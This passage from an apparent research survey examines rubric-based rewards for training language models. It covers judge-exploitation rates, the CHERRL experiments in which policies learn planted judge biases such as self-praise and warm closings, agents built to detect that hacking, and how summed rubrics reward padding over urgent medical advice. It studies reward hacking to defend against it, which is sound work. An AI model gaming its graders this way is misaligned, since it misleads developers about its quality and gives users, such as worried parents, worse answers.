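Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what a policy learns is real. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts per field. For each criterion $c$ of these prompts, let $n_c(t)$ be 1 if the training judge passes the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not pass it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $u_c(t)$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it at $t$, and 0 otherwise. If $w_c$ is the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

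$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,n_c(t)\,u_c(t)}{\sum_c w_c\,n_c(t)}.$$

Suppose the answer to the parent newly earns 3 points for warning signs and 2 for fluids, but the whole panel finds no warning signs in it. The exploitation rate is then 3/5, or 60%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the newly earned points in both fields were ones the whole panel rejected. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rate for larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) trained with the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave these policies higher scores overall.

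The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at misleading the judge. As real improvements run out, false credits make up a larger share of the new points even if their number stays the same. The policy also writes new answers at each checkpoint, so a criterion can count as newly passed by chance. The scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training judge's score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

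As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested both policies on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. The paper says the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the scores it lists give about 19%. By either figure, that policy kept most of its improvement on HealthBench, though training it past step 200 did harm.

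### Three kinds of wrong verdict

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had newly passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described each failure in one sentence, without mentioning the topic. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The examples below apply the categories to the fever question.

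| Failure | Share | Example of a criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Lists warning signs and explains why each is serious" | A list of warning signs without explanations |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | "Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care" | "Very young babies can get sick quickly" |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | "Explains how to take a rectal temperature" | A general paragraph about thermometers |

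In most failures on compound criteria, the answer was missing part of an "A and B" requirement. In the rest, it gave too short a list, such as two items when the criterion required three. Implied content includes cases where the answer contains the main claim but not a required reason or qualification. In most cases of loose matching, the judge checked only whether the answer was on topic, and in the rest it accepted a related but different concept.

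Over a third of the failures occurred on compound criteria, even though the judges had explicit instructions to pass such a criterion only if the answer met every part, apart from items offered as examples. Splitting these criteria might have prevented some of the errors. It would not help with the other two kinds of error, because a judge can read an unstated claim into an answer however short the criterion is.

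The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from rubric grading itself and not from one model's weaknesses. But the same two models described and sorted every case, so some of the similarity may come from how they categorize failures.

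### Deciding when to stop training

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the criteria. They put the criteria $C$ into the policy's instructions, let it write ten answers to each prompt $x$, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write these answers without seeing the criteria. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

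$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big],$$

where $o$ runs over the answers written with the criteria in view. The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted.

Answers written with the criteria in view make a good target because the policy can already follow the criteria when it sees them. In medicine, the panel scored such answers at 0.75 even before training, while the policy without the criteria never scored above 0.38 in the run with the weak judge. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

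However, stopping early gained little in these runs. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint chosen by the gap had a panel score at most 0.13% lower than the best checkpoint's, and the one chosen by the training judge scored 0.45% to 1.81% lower. The gap also can't be used to identify which criteria the judge gets wrong, or what the criteria leave out, because it measures progress toward answers written to satisfy those same criteria. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, although in medicine judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

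### How far the panel can be trusted

All these results depend on the panel being the better judge. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from human experts in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails so the more common label doesn't dominate the score.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
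| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. So when the panel rejects a point that GPT-OSS-120B awarded, an expert might agree with either. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation in the strong-judge runs may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. The results for the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, are more reliable because it agreed less with the experts in both fields and the HealthBench scores also fell.

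Mahmoud and colleagues consider their exploitation rates a lower bound, because a single dissenting panel member keeps a point from counting as wrong. The rates are a lower bound only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, and the experts' labels don't support that. The unanimous panel was no more accurate than its best member, which suggests that the three models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that together their verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

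The experts also graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than answers from a policy trained to score well, so this test has the same weakness as any audit of ordinary outputs. A policy can mislead a judge it never trained against. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced outputs that also misled the stronger judge used to check them. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share errors with the training judges. They also trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

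### Planting biases in a judge

One way around the lack of a trustworthy judge is to plant an error and watch for it. Wang and colleagues did this with CHERRL, a training environment in which the reward is a rubric score plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the feature was worth half of full marks. The four features tested were certain words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following.

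They defined the start of hacking as the point when both the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature had passed certain thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The benchmark scores in the table are for HealthBench after training on HealthBench, and for IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, after training on VerInstruct.

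| Training data | Planted preference | Step where hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
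| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The policy never exploited the preference for a fixed format on HealthBench or for warm phrases on VerInstruct, probably because such outputs are rare there. In the other six runs, it scored lower than a policy trained without the bonus. After learning self-praise, it scored lower than it had before training (42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench).

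The odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful outputs in the first 60 steps, helps explain the timing. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful outputs, so training for quality also made it more frequent, while a ratio below 1 means training for quality discouraged it. Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios were exploited sooner, but this is only suggestive because each dataset had just three runs. The order does not hold when the two datasets are combined.

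Once the policy had found a feature, how fast the feature spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The format was the only feature that spread slowly after hacking began. The policy found features sooner when the bonus was larger. In the HealthBench run with planted words, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

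Because the starting point of each hack is known, CHERRL can also test methods for detecting it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, outputs, rubrics and scores from training but not the separate clean reward. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down the step where that count began to rise sharply. Over the six hacked runs, the better version of the agent missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, detected the hacking in every run but was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor that read a few outputs and their reasoning at 16 fixed points did not flag hacking in any of the three HealthBench runs. Warm phrases or self-praise can look harmless in a single answer, and a reader can see the change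 only by comparing it with earlier answers.

The agent was better at identifying when the hacking occurred than what caused it. In the HealthBench run with planted words, one version of the agent attributed the hacking to longer answers and the other to self-praise, although both cited the phrase "feel free", which was part of the actual shortcut. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without hacking.

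## How adding up criteria lets easy ones pay for a missed important one

Even a judge that made no mistakes would score Answer B higher than Answer A (10/15 against 8/15), although only Answer A tells the parent when to seek urgent care. Making up for a failed important criterion by passing easier ones is called compensation.

With the same criteria, weights and verdicts, the ranking changes if answers earn credit only for complete groups of criteria. Suppose urgent care and the baby's age form one group, worth 8 points, and the other three criteria form a second group, worth 7. Answer A completes the first group and scores 8/15, while Answer B completes only the second and scores 7/15.

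The choice of groups matters as much as the decision to group. Suppose one group contains urgent care, temperature and warning signs, and another contains age and fluids. Answer A then completes neither group and scores 0, while Answer B scores 5/15.

### When a weighted sum is justified

Economists and decision analysts have worked out when a sum of separate scores can represent how much someone values a thing with several attributes. Gerard Debreu proved the central theorem in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned its condition into a practical test in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The condition, called preferential independence, is that a person's ranking of options that differ only in some attributes must not depend on the values of the attributes they share. For example, a buyer who prefers a small fast car to a large slow one when both are cheap must also prefer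 it when both are expensive. If at least three attributes matter, each varies continuously, and the condition holds for every set of attributes, then some sum represents the person's preferences. For yes-or-no criteria, the condition is still necessary but does not always guarantee that such a sum exists.

In a weighted sum, passing a criterion adds the same number of points whatever else the answer contains. This doesn't suit the fever rubric well. Advice on fluids helps a parent who also knows when to see a doctor, but without that knowledge, it might encourage the parent of a newborn to stay at home and wait. The same advice can therefore improve one answer and make another worse, and no fixed weight can represent both effects.

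A sum can give one criterion strict priority if its weight exceeds all the lower weights combined. If urgent care were worth 11 points, no answer without it could outscore an answer with it, because the other four criteria add up to 10. This is impractical for long lists, because putting thirty criteria in strict order of priority would require the largest weight to be more than 268 million times the smallest.

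A criterion's effective weight can also differ from its weight in the rubric. Some developers replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number for how confident the judge is that the output meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's reward gain $\Delta_k$ as the judge's average score when outputs meet the criterion minus its average score when they don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ then has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$. If the gain is 0.5 for urgent care and 0.9 for fluids, their weights of 5 and 2 become effective weights of 2.5 and 1.8.

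That paper defines the better output as the one that meets more criteria, so it treats compensation as correct. Even with equal weights, the criteria had unequal influence, but using true labels to equalize their gains made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of outputs ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

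### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how training with a weighted sum of criteria affects medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts and criteria from RubricHub, for 300 steps with each of three random seeds. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage, which developers usually report, is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

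In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger one, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's runs and tracked 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

The smaller model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that conversation. One criterion requires an emergency referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the parent from seeking care. In another conversation, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

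The score fell under all three judges, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), and it did worst on complex responses. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge, it fell by only 8.2 points. The two judges from other families also compared answers without a rubric, and the untrained model won 66% of the decided pairs under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 94% under GPT-5.6-luna.

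### The incentive before training

If a sum rewards the wrong behavior, the effect should be measurable before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that resemble what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed. The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale for the summed rubric, the same criteria in groups, and ProRubric, the researchers' own method, which also rewrites the groups.

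| Edit to the answer | Summed | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the score is a sum, naming one more item raises it far more than deleting the key advice lowers it. An answer with both edits would score about six points higher if the two effects add up. This is partly because one criterion in a list of thirty equally weighted criteria is worth at most 3.3 points, however much depends on it. The needless test doesn't lower the score because no criterion forbids it.

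Grouping criteria removes the points for naming an item. A response then has fewer easy points to make up for leaving out the key advice, but the penalty for that omission stays the same.

### Credit for complete groups

Before training, ProRubric uses a language model to sort 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then uses the description to give each group one yes-or-no verdict.

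The effect on incentives follows from a short calculation. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, where complying with a criterion for a fault means avoiding the fault. Group $k$ contains the criteria $I_k$, and its weight $W_k$ is the sum of their absolute weights. The score is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Suppose the policy complies with criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The expected value of each product is then the product of the probabilities. Only one group contains $p_i$, so the effect of a small increase in $p_i$ on the expected score is

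$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\neq i}p_j .$$

In a plain sum with positive weights, the same derivative is the constant $w_i/\sum_j w_j$. With groups, the derivative depends on how likely the answer is to pass the group's other criteria. The table shows both incentives for the fever rubric, using made-up probabilities and the first grouping.

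| Criterion | Chance of passing | Incentive, summed | Incentive, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Asks the age | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Advises fluids | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Lists warning signs | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Grouping strengthens the incentive to mention urgent care because the model nearly always asks the age, leaving urgent care as the only missing piece. If the model asked the age only 20% of the time, the incentive to mention urgent care would fall to 0.11, a third of the incentive under the sum. The same effect may explain why deleting the key advice lowered the score so little under grouping, since an answer that already fails the group can't lose more points there.

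Even when criteria are grouped, points from one group can make up for failing another. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric condenses the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected examinations and 20 for clear communication. An answer that never sends the user to a doctor can still earn 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The emergency group also fails if the answer doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking, so an otherwise clear referral can earn none of that group's 59 points.

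### How much of the loss comes from the sum

The paper attributes the fall in appropriateness to the way the criteria are combined into one score. To test this, the researchers changed the reward in several ways and retrained the smaller model. The KL penalty in the table penalizes the model for drifting from its behavior before training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
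|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Summed, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole list, one rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
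| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric, strong KL penalty | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Length alone does not explain the loss, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the only rubric-trained models that scored above 45 wrote fewer than 5,000 characters on average.

The revised weights made no difference either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. But three easy criteria can still offset one that counts triple, so the experiment rules out moderate reweighting but not weights large enough for one critical criterion to outweigh all the easy ones combined. Gunjal and colleagues also found that weights mattered little. When they removed importance labels from their rubrics,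 the trained model's HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but prevented most of the gain in coverage. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the summed rubric scored 27.9 and 27.7. The researchers had set two tests in advance, requiring ProRubric to lead by at least 10 points under the mildest penalty and at least 5 under the strongest. It passed the first with a lead of 11.1 points but failed the second with a lead of 4.3.

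Training with the summed rubric lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, and changing the aggregation recovered part of that loss. Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered 8.9 points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Both gains also appeared in the larger model. Most of the loss remained, however, and every model trained with a rubric reward, even ProRubric with the strong penalty, scored below the untrained model on appropriateness.

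It is less clear that the improvement comes from requiring criteria to hold together. A single rating of the whole list recovered 10.7 points, as many as ProRubric within the margin of error, even though a judge who gives one rating from 1 to 10 can let a strong point make up for a weak one. ProRubric with partial credit also did about as well as the all-or-nothing version, so the researchers don't claim that an all-or-nothing rule is better. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns credit separately.

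These variants also change the judge's task. A judge that rates the answer as a whole can mark it down for making the referral hard to find, even if no criterion mentions that. In the grouped variant, the judge gives a single verdict on whether several criteria all hold. A test that collected a separate verdict on each criterion and multiplied them afterward would change only the aggregation.

Two other results suggest further causes. The researchers kept the sum but added one criterion requiring the answer to be direct, relevant and suited to the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as from grouping, which fits the rival explanation that the rubric leaves out something important. And a model trained to imitate high-scoring answers from RubricHub reached 66.3, well above the untrained model. Those answers were the best of six by rubric score, so light selection by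 that score did not do the same harm as training a model to maximize it.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other fields. Because the physicians' criteria cover only medicine, they measured appropriateness with four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed this score. The last two columns show how much the summed reward rises when an edit names an item or adds relevant material that nobody requested.

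| Field | Change, summed | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

An answer can often earn points on medical criteria just by mentioning something, but science criteria require steps such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming the step earns nothing. Extra material still raises scores in science, and it makes answers less focused.

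The explanation doesn't extend to writing. The summed reward favors added material there almost as strongly as in medicine, and adding it to the untrained model's answers hurt focus more than in any other field. Yet training made writing more appropriate. The researchers suggest that models may integrate new material into a story or essay instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. The fields also differ in their rubrics. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and include negative weights, while the others average 27 to 32 positive criteria.

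In science, rating the whole list or regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so most of ProRubric's benefit there depended on rewriting the criteria. The two judges disagreed about whether training on the sum had made the science answers worse. Comparing whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 90% of decided pairs. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those qualities differently. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained model.

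Summed rubrics can work better for tasks that call for completeness. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions where the aim is to cover the literature, the model trained with the summed rubric scored 62.9 and the one trained with ProRubric scored 61.1, because the ProRubric model sometimes summarized the main approaches and left out niche ones. Across all seven benchmarks in the paper, the smaller model averaged 1.3 points higher when trained with ProRubric than with the summed rubric.

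### The cost of requiring everything

Giving credit only to outputs that pass every criterion removes compensation completely, but it also removes most of the information in the score. Suppose a rubric has thirty criteria and a model passes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The average summed score is 0.9, but the chance of passing all thirty is

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.04.$$

If the model writes eight answers per prompt, as in the ProRubric experiments, then for 71% of prompts none of the eight meets every criterion. All eight score zero, even if one meets 29 criteria, so the prompt contributes nothing to training.

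*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of reward levels. A single yes-or-no check can give at most two levels, while a weighted sum can give as many as one for each combination of verdicts. The fever rubric has 14 possible scores when its criteria are summed, four when they are split into two all-or-nothing groups, and two when an answer must pass every criterion. Smaller groups keep more of the signal. With thirty criteria in five groups of six, the same model passes all six criteria in a given group 53% of the time.

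When ProRubric used a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, but appropriateness was just as high. The drop in coverage is smaller than you would expect from the calculation for thirty criteria, perhaps because the judge compared each answer with one rewritten description instead of enforcing thirty separate requirements.

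Another compromise is to require only the essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so additional criteria can raise the score only of an answer that passes this test. If urgent care were the only essential criterion in the fever rubric, Answer A would keep its 8/15 and Answer B would get 0. The full method, which also uses a program to check criteria where possible, beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks.

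In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, violating one strict criterion gives a penalty score to the whole dimension it belongs to, but not to other dimensions. The final reward is a weighted average over dimensions, so a high score on one can still offset the penalty on another.

### Credit without its prerequisite

Sometimes one criterion matters only if another holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a sum ignores such relations. An answer may earn points for using evidence well even though the facts the evidence supports are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer even though it gave no medical advice. The paper calls this false credit propagation. Each verdict can be correct, so a better judge would not solve the problem.

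Their method, GEAR, reduces a criterion's credit when its prerequisite is missing. For each rubric, a language model first maps which criteria depend on which others. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if prerequisite $j$ is entirely absent. The researchers set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. If every $\lambda_{ji}$ is 1, the method reduces to the plain sum.

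In the fever rubric, a list of warning signs is of limited use to a parent who doesn't know that the signs call for urgent care. If the urgent-care criterion is a strong prerequisite for the warning-signs criterion, Answer B earns 0.6 points for its list instead of 3. Its score falls from 10/15 to 7.6/15, just below Answer A's 8/15. With a weak prerequisite, B would score 8.8/15 and still beat A.

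Lv and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and changed only how they combined the criteria into a score. The scores below are averages over benchmarks for medicine, writing and law.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit without the prerequisite | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Removing all credit for criteria that depend on a failed prerequisite gave worse results than ignoring prerequisites. Lv and colleagues suggest that this strict rule throws away valid credit when the judge makes mistakes, since wrongly failing one prerequisite cancels everything that depends on it. In 300 cases labeled by people, the strict rule kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

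This result makes the success of grouping in medicine harder to interpret. The strict rule, which combines the judge's separate verdicts, did worse than a sum. With ProRubric and its grouped variant, the judge gives one verdict on several criteria together, and these methods did better. Their advantage may therefore come partly from asking the judge a different question. However, the studies used different models and measures, and Lv and colleagues scored answers against each benchmark's criteria, which is closer to measuring coverage than appropriateness.

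The score also depends on which criteria the map of dependencies connects. On the medical benchmark, the real map led to a score of 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 55.8 for random connections. Two people checked 180 of the real map's connections and judged about 92% valid, but they did not look for missing ones. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, such as two treatments when a good answer needs only one of them.

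Developers can get part of the benefit without changing how scores are combined by writing the condition into the criterion, for example "lists warning signs and says that they call for urgent care." This raised the average score across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. However, combining requirements this way creates compound criteria, and judges often give credit for these when a response meets only half of the criterion.

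## Whether passing every criterion makes an output good

If an answer must pass every criterion, its strengths on some can't make up for failures on others, and a perfect judge would never pass it on a criterion it fails. Even then, a reply to the parent could pass all five fever criteria and be dangerous. It could ask the baby's age, suggest frequent feeds, explain how to use a thermometer, list limpness and trouble breathing as warning signs, and tell the parent to seek urgent care if the fever lasts five days. The judge would be correct to pass it on every criterion, giving it 15/15. But a baby under three months with a fever needs to see a doctor the same day, so a parent who followed this reply would wait too long to get care for a six-week-old. The criterion on urgent care only requires the answer to say when to seek it, so a wrong time also passes.

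A reply about a child's fever can give the right time to seek urgent care and still recommend an adult dose of a painkiller, or put the urgent advice after three pages on thermometers, where a frightened parent may never reach it. Someone who notices these problems can add a criterion for each, but the longer list will still pass a reply that recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children.

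Let $G$ be the set of good outputs for a prompt and $P_j$ the set of outputs that pass criterion $j$. A criterion is necessary if it excludes no good output, and a list of $k$ criteria is jointly sufficient if it admits no bad one:

$$G\subseteq P_j\ \text{ (necessary)},\qquad P_1\cap\dots\cap P_k\subseteq G\ \text{ (jointly sufficient)}.$$

Passing every necessary criterion shows that an output is good only if the criteria are also jointly sufficient, although failing any one of them shows that it is not good. Adding a criterion can bring a list closer to joint sufficiency because it can only shrink the set of outputs that pass everything, but it may also exclude good outputs. For example, a reply that gives separate advice for each age group doesn't need to ask the baby's age, but it would fail a criterion that requires asking.

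A rubric can meet the usual definition without its criteria being jointly sufficient, meaning that any output that passes them all is good. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organized, independent of one another and open to verification. The reply that tells the parent to wait five days could still pass a fever rubric with all four properties. Dash and colleagues asked a language model for jointly sufficient lists, but a model can still leave out criteria that are needed.

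### How many outputs share the same verdicts

A simple counting argument seems to show that no short list could be jointly sufficient. With $K$ yes-or-no criteria there are at most $2^K$ patterns of verdicts, so the criteria sort all possible outputs into at most $2^K$ classes. Thirty criteria allow about a billion. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, can write $50{,}000^{1000}\approx 10^{4699}$ different outputs of 1,000 tokens. At least one class must therefore contain at least

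$$\frac{50{,}000^{1000}}{2^{30}}\approx 10^{4690}$$

outputs. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If a writer had only two sensible choices for each token, some class would still contain about $10^{292}$ outputs.

Many different outputs can pass every criterion on a list without making the list insufficient, as long as all of those outputs are good. The single criterion "Is this output good?" sorts outputs into only two classes, yet passing it is both necessary and sufficient for being good. The number of criteria does limit how many levels of quality a list can distinguish. Separating outputs into $m$ levels requires at least $\log_2 m$ criteria, so a ranking with 1,000 levels needs at least ten. Accepting or rejecting an output requires only two levels, which one criterion can provide. Whether passing every criterion guarantees that an output is good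 therefore depends on what the criteria are about, not on how many there are.

### Why sufficient criteria are hard to judge

Developers write rubrics because they don't have a perfect judge of whether an output is good, which would make every other criterion unnecessary. The criteria in a rubric are easier to answer than "Is this output good?", mostly because they leave out part of what makes an output good.

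| Criterion | What the judge needs to know | A bad reply that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | How to read | Advises waiting five days |
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs a doctor the same day | How to read | Says so, then recommends an adult dose |
| Contains nothing that could harm the baby | Pediatrics | Offers sympathy but no advice |
| Is a good reply for this parent | Pediatrics, and what this parent needs | None |

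A judge can confirm that a reply lists warning signs by finding one passage, but confirming that nothing in it could harm the baby requires examining every statement and knowing the ways it could do harm. The second criterion is a single yes-or-no question, but it covers more possible faults than anyone could list.

A criterion can be both sufficient and easy to judge if developers are willing to reject most good outputs. For example, a hospital could approve one leaflet on fever and accept only replies that copy it word for word. A program could check this, and every accepted reply would be as good as the leaflet. But nearly every other good reply would fail. Criteria based on a single reference answer can also reject good replies, though to a lesser extent.

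For some tasks, an output that passes every criterion is good. The criterion that the answer to 17 × 23 equals 391 is necessary, sufficient and easy to check. The education researcher Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes a broader group of such tasks, mostly in technological fields. If students have to design a method for solving a class of problems, a teacher can test whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. If nothing else matters, these three criteria fully define quality for the task. Essays, reports and clinical consultations are different, because people recognize a good one without having a complete definition of what makes it good.

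### Qualities that belong to the whole

Many criteria are local, meaning that a judge can answer them from one passage. Local criteria miss problems in how the passages of a long output relate to one another, because each passage may be fine on its own.

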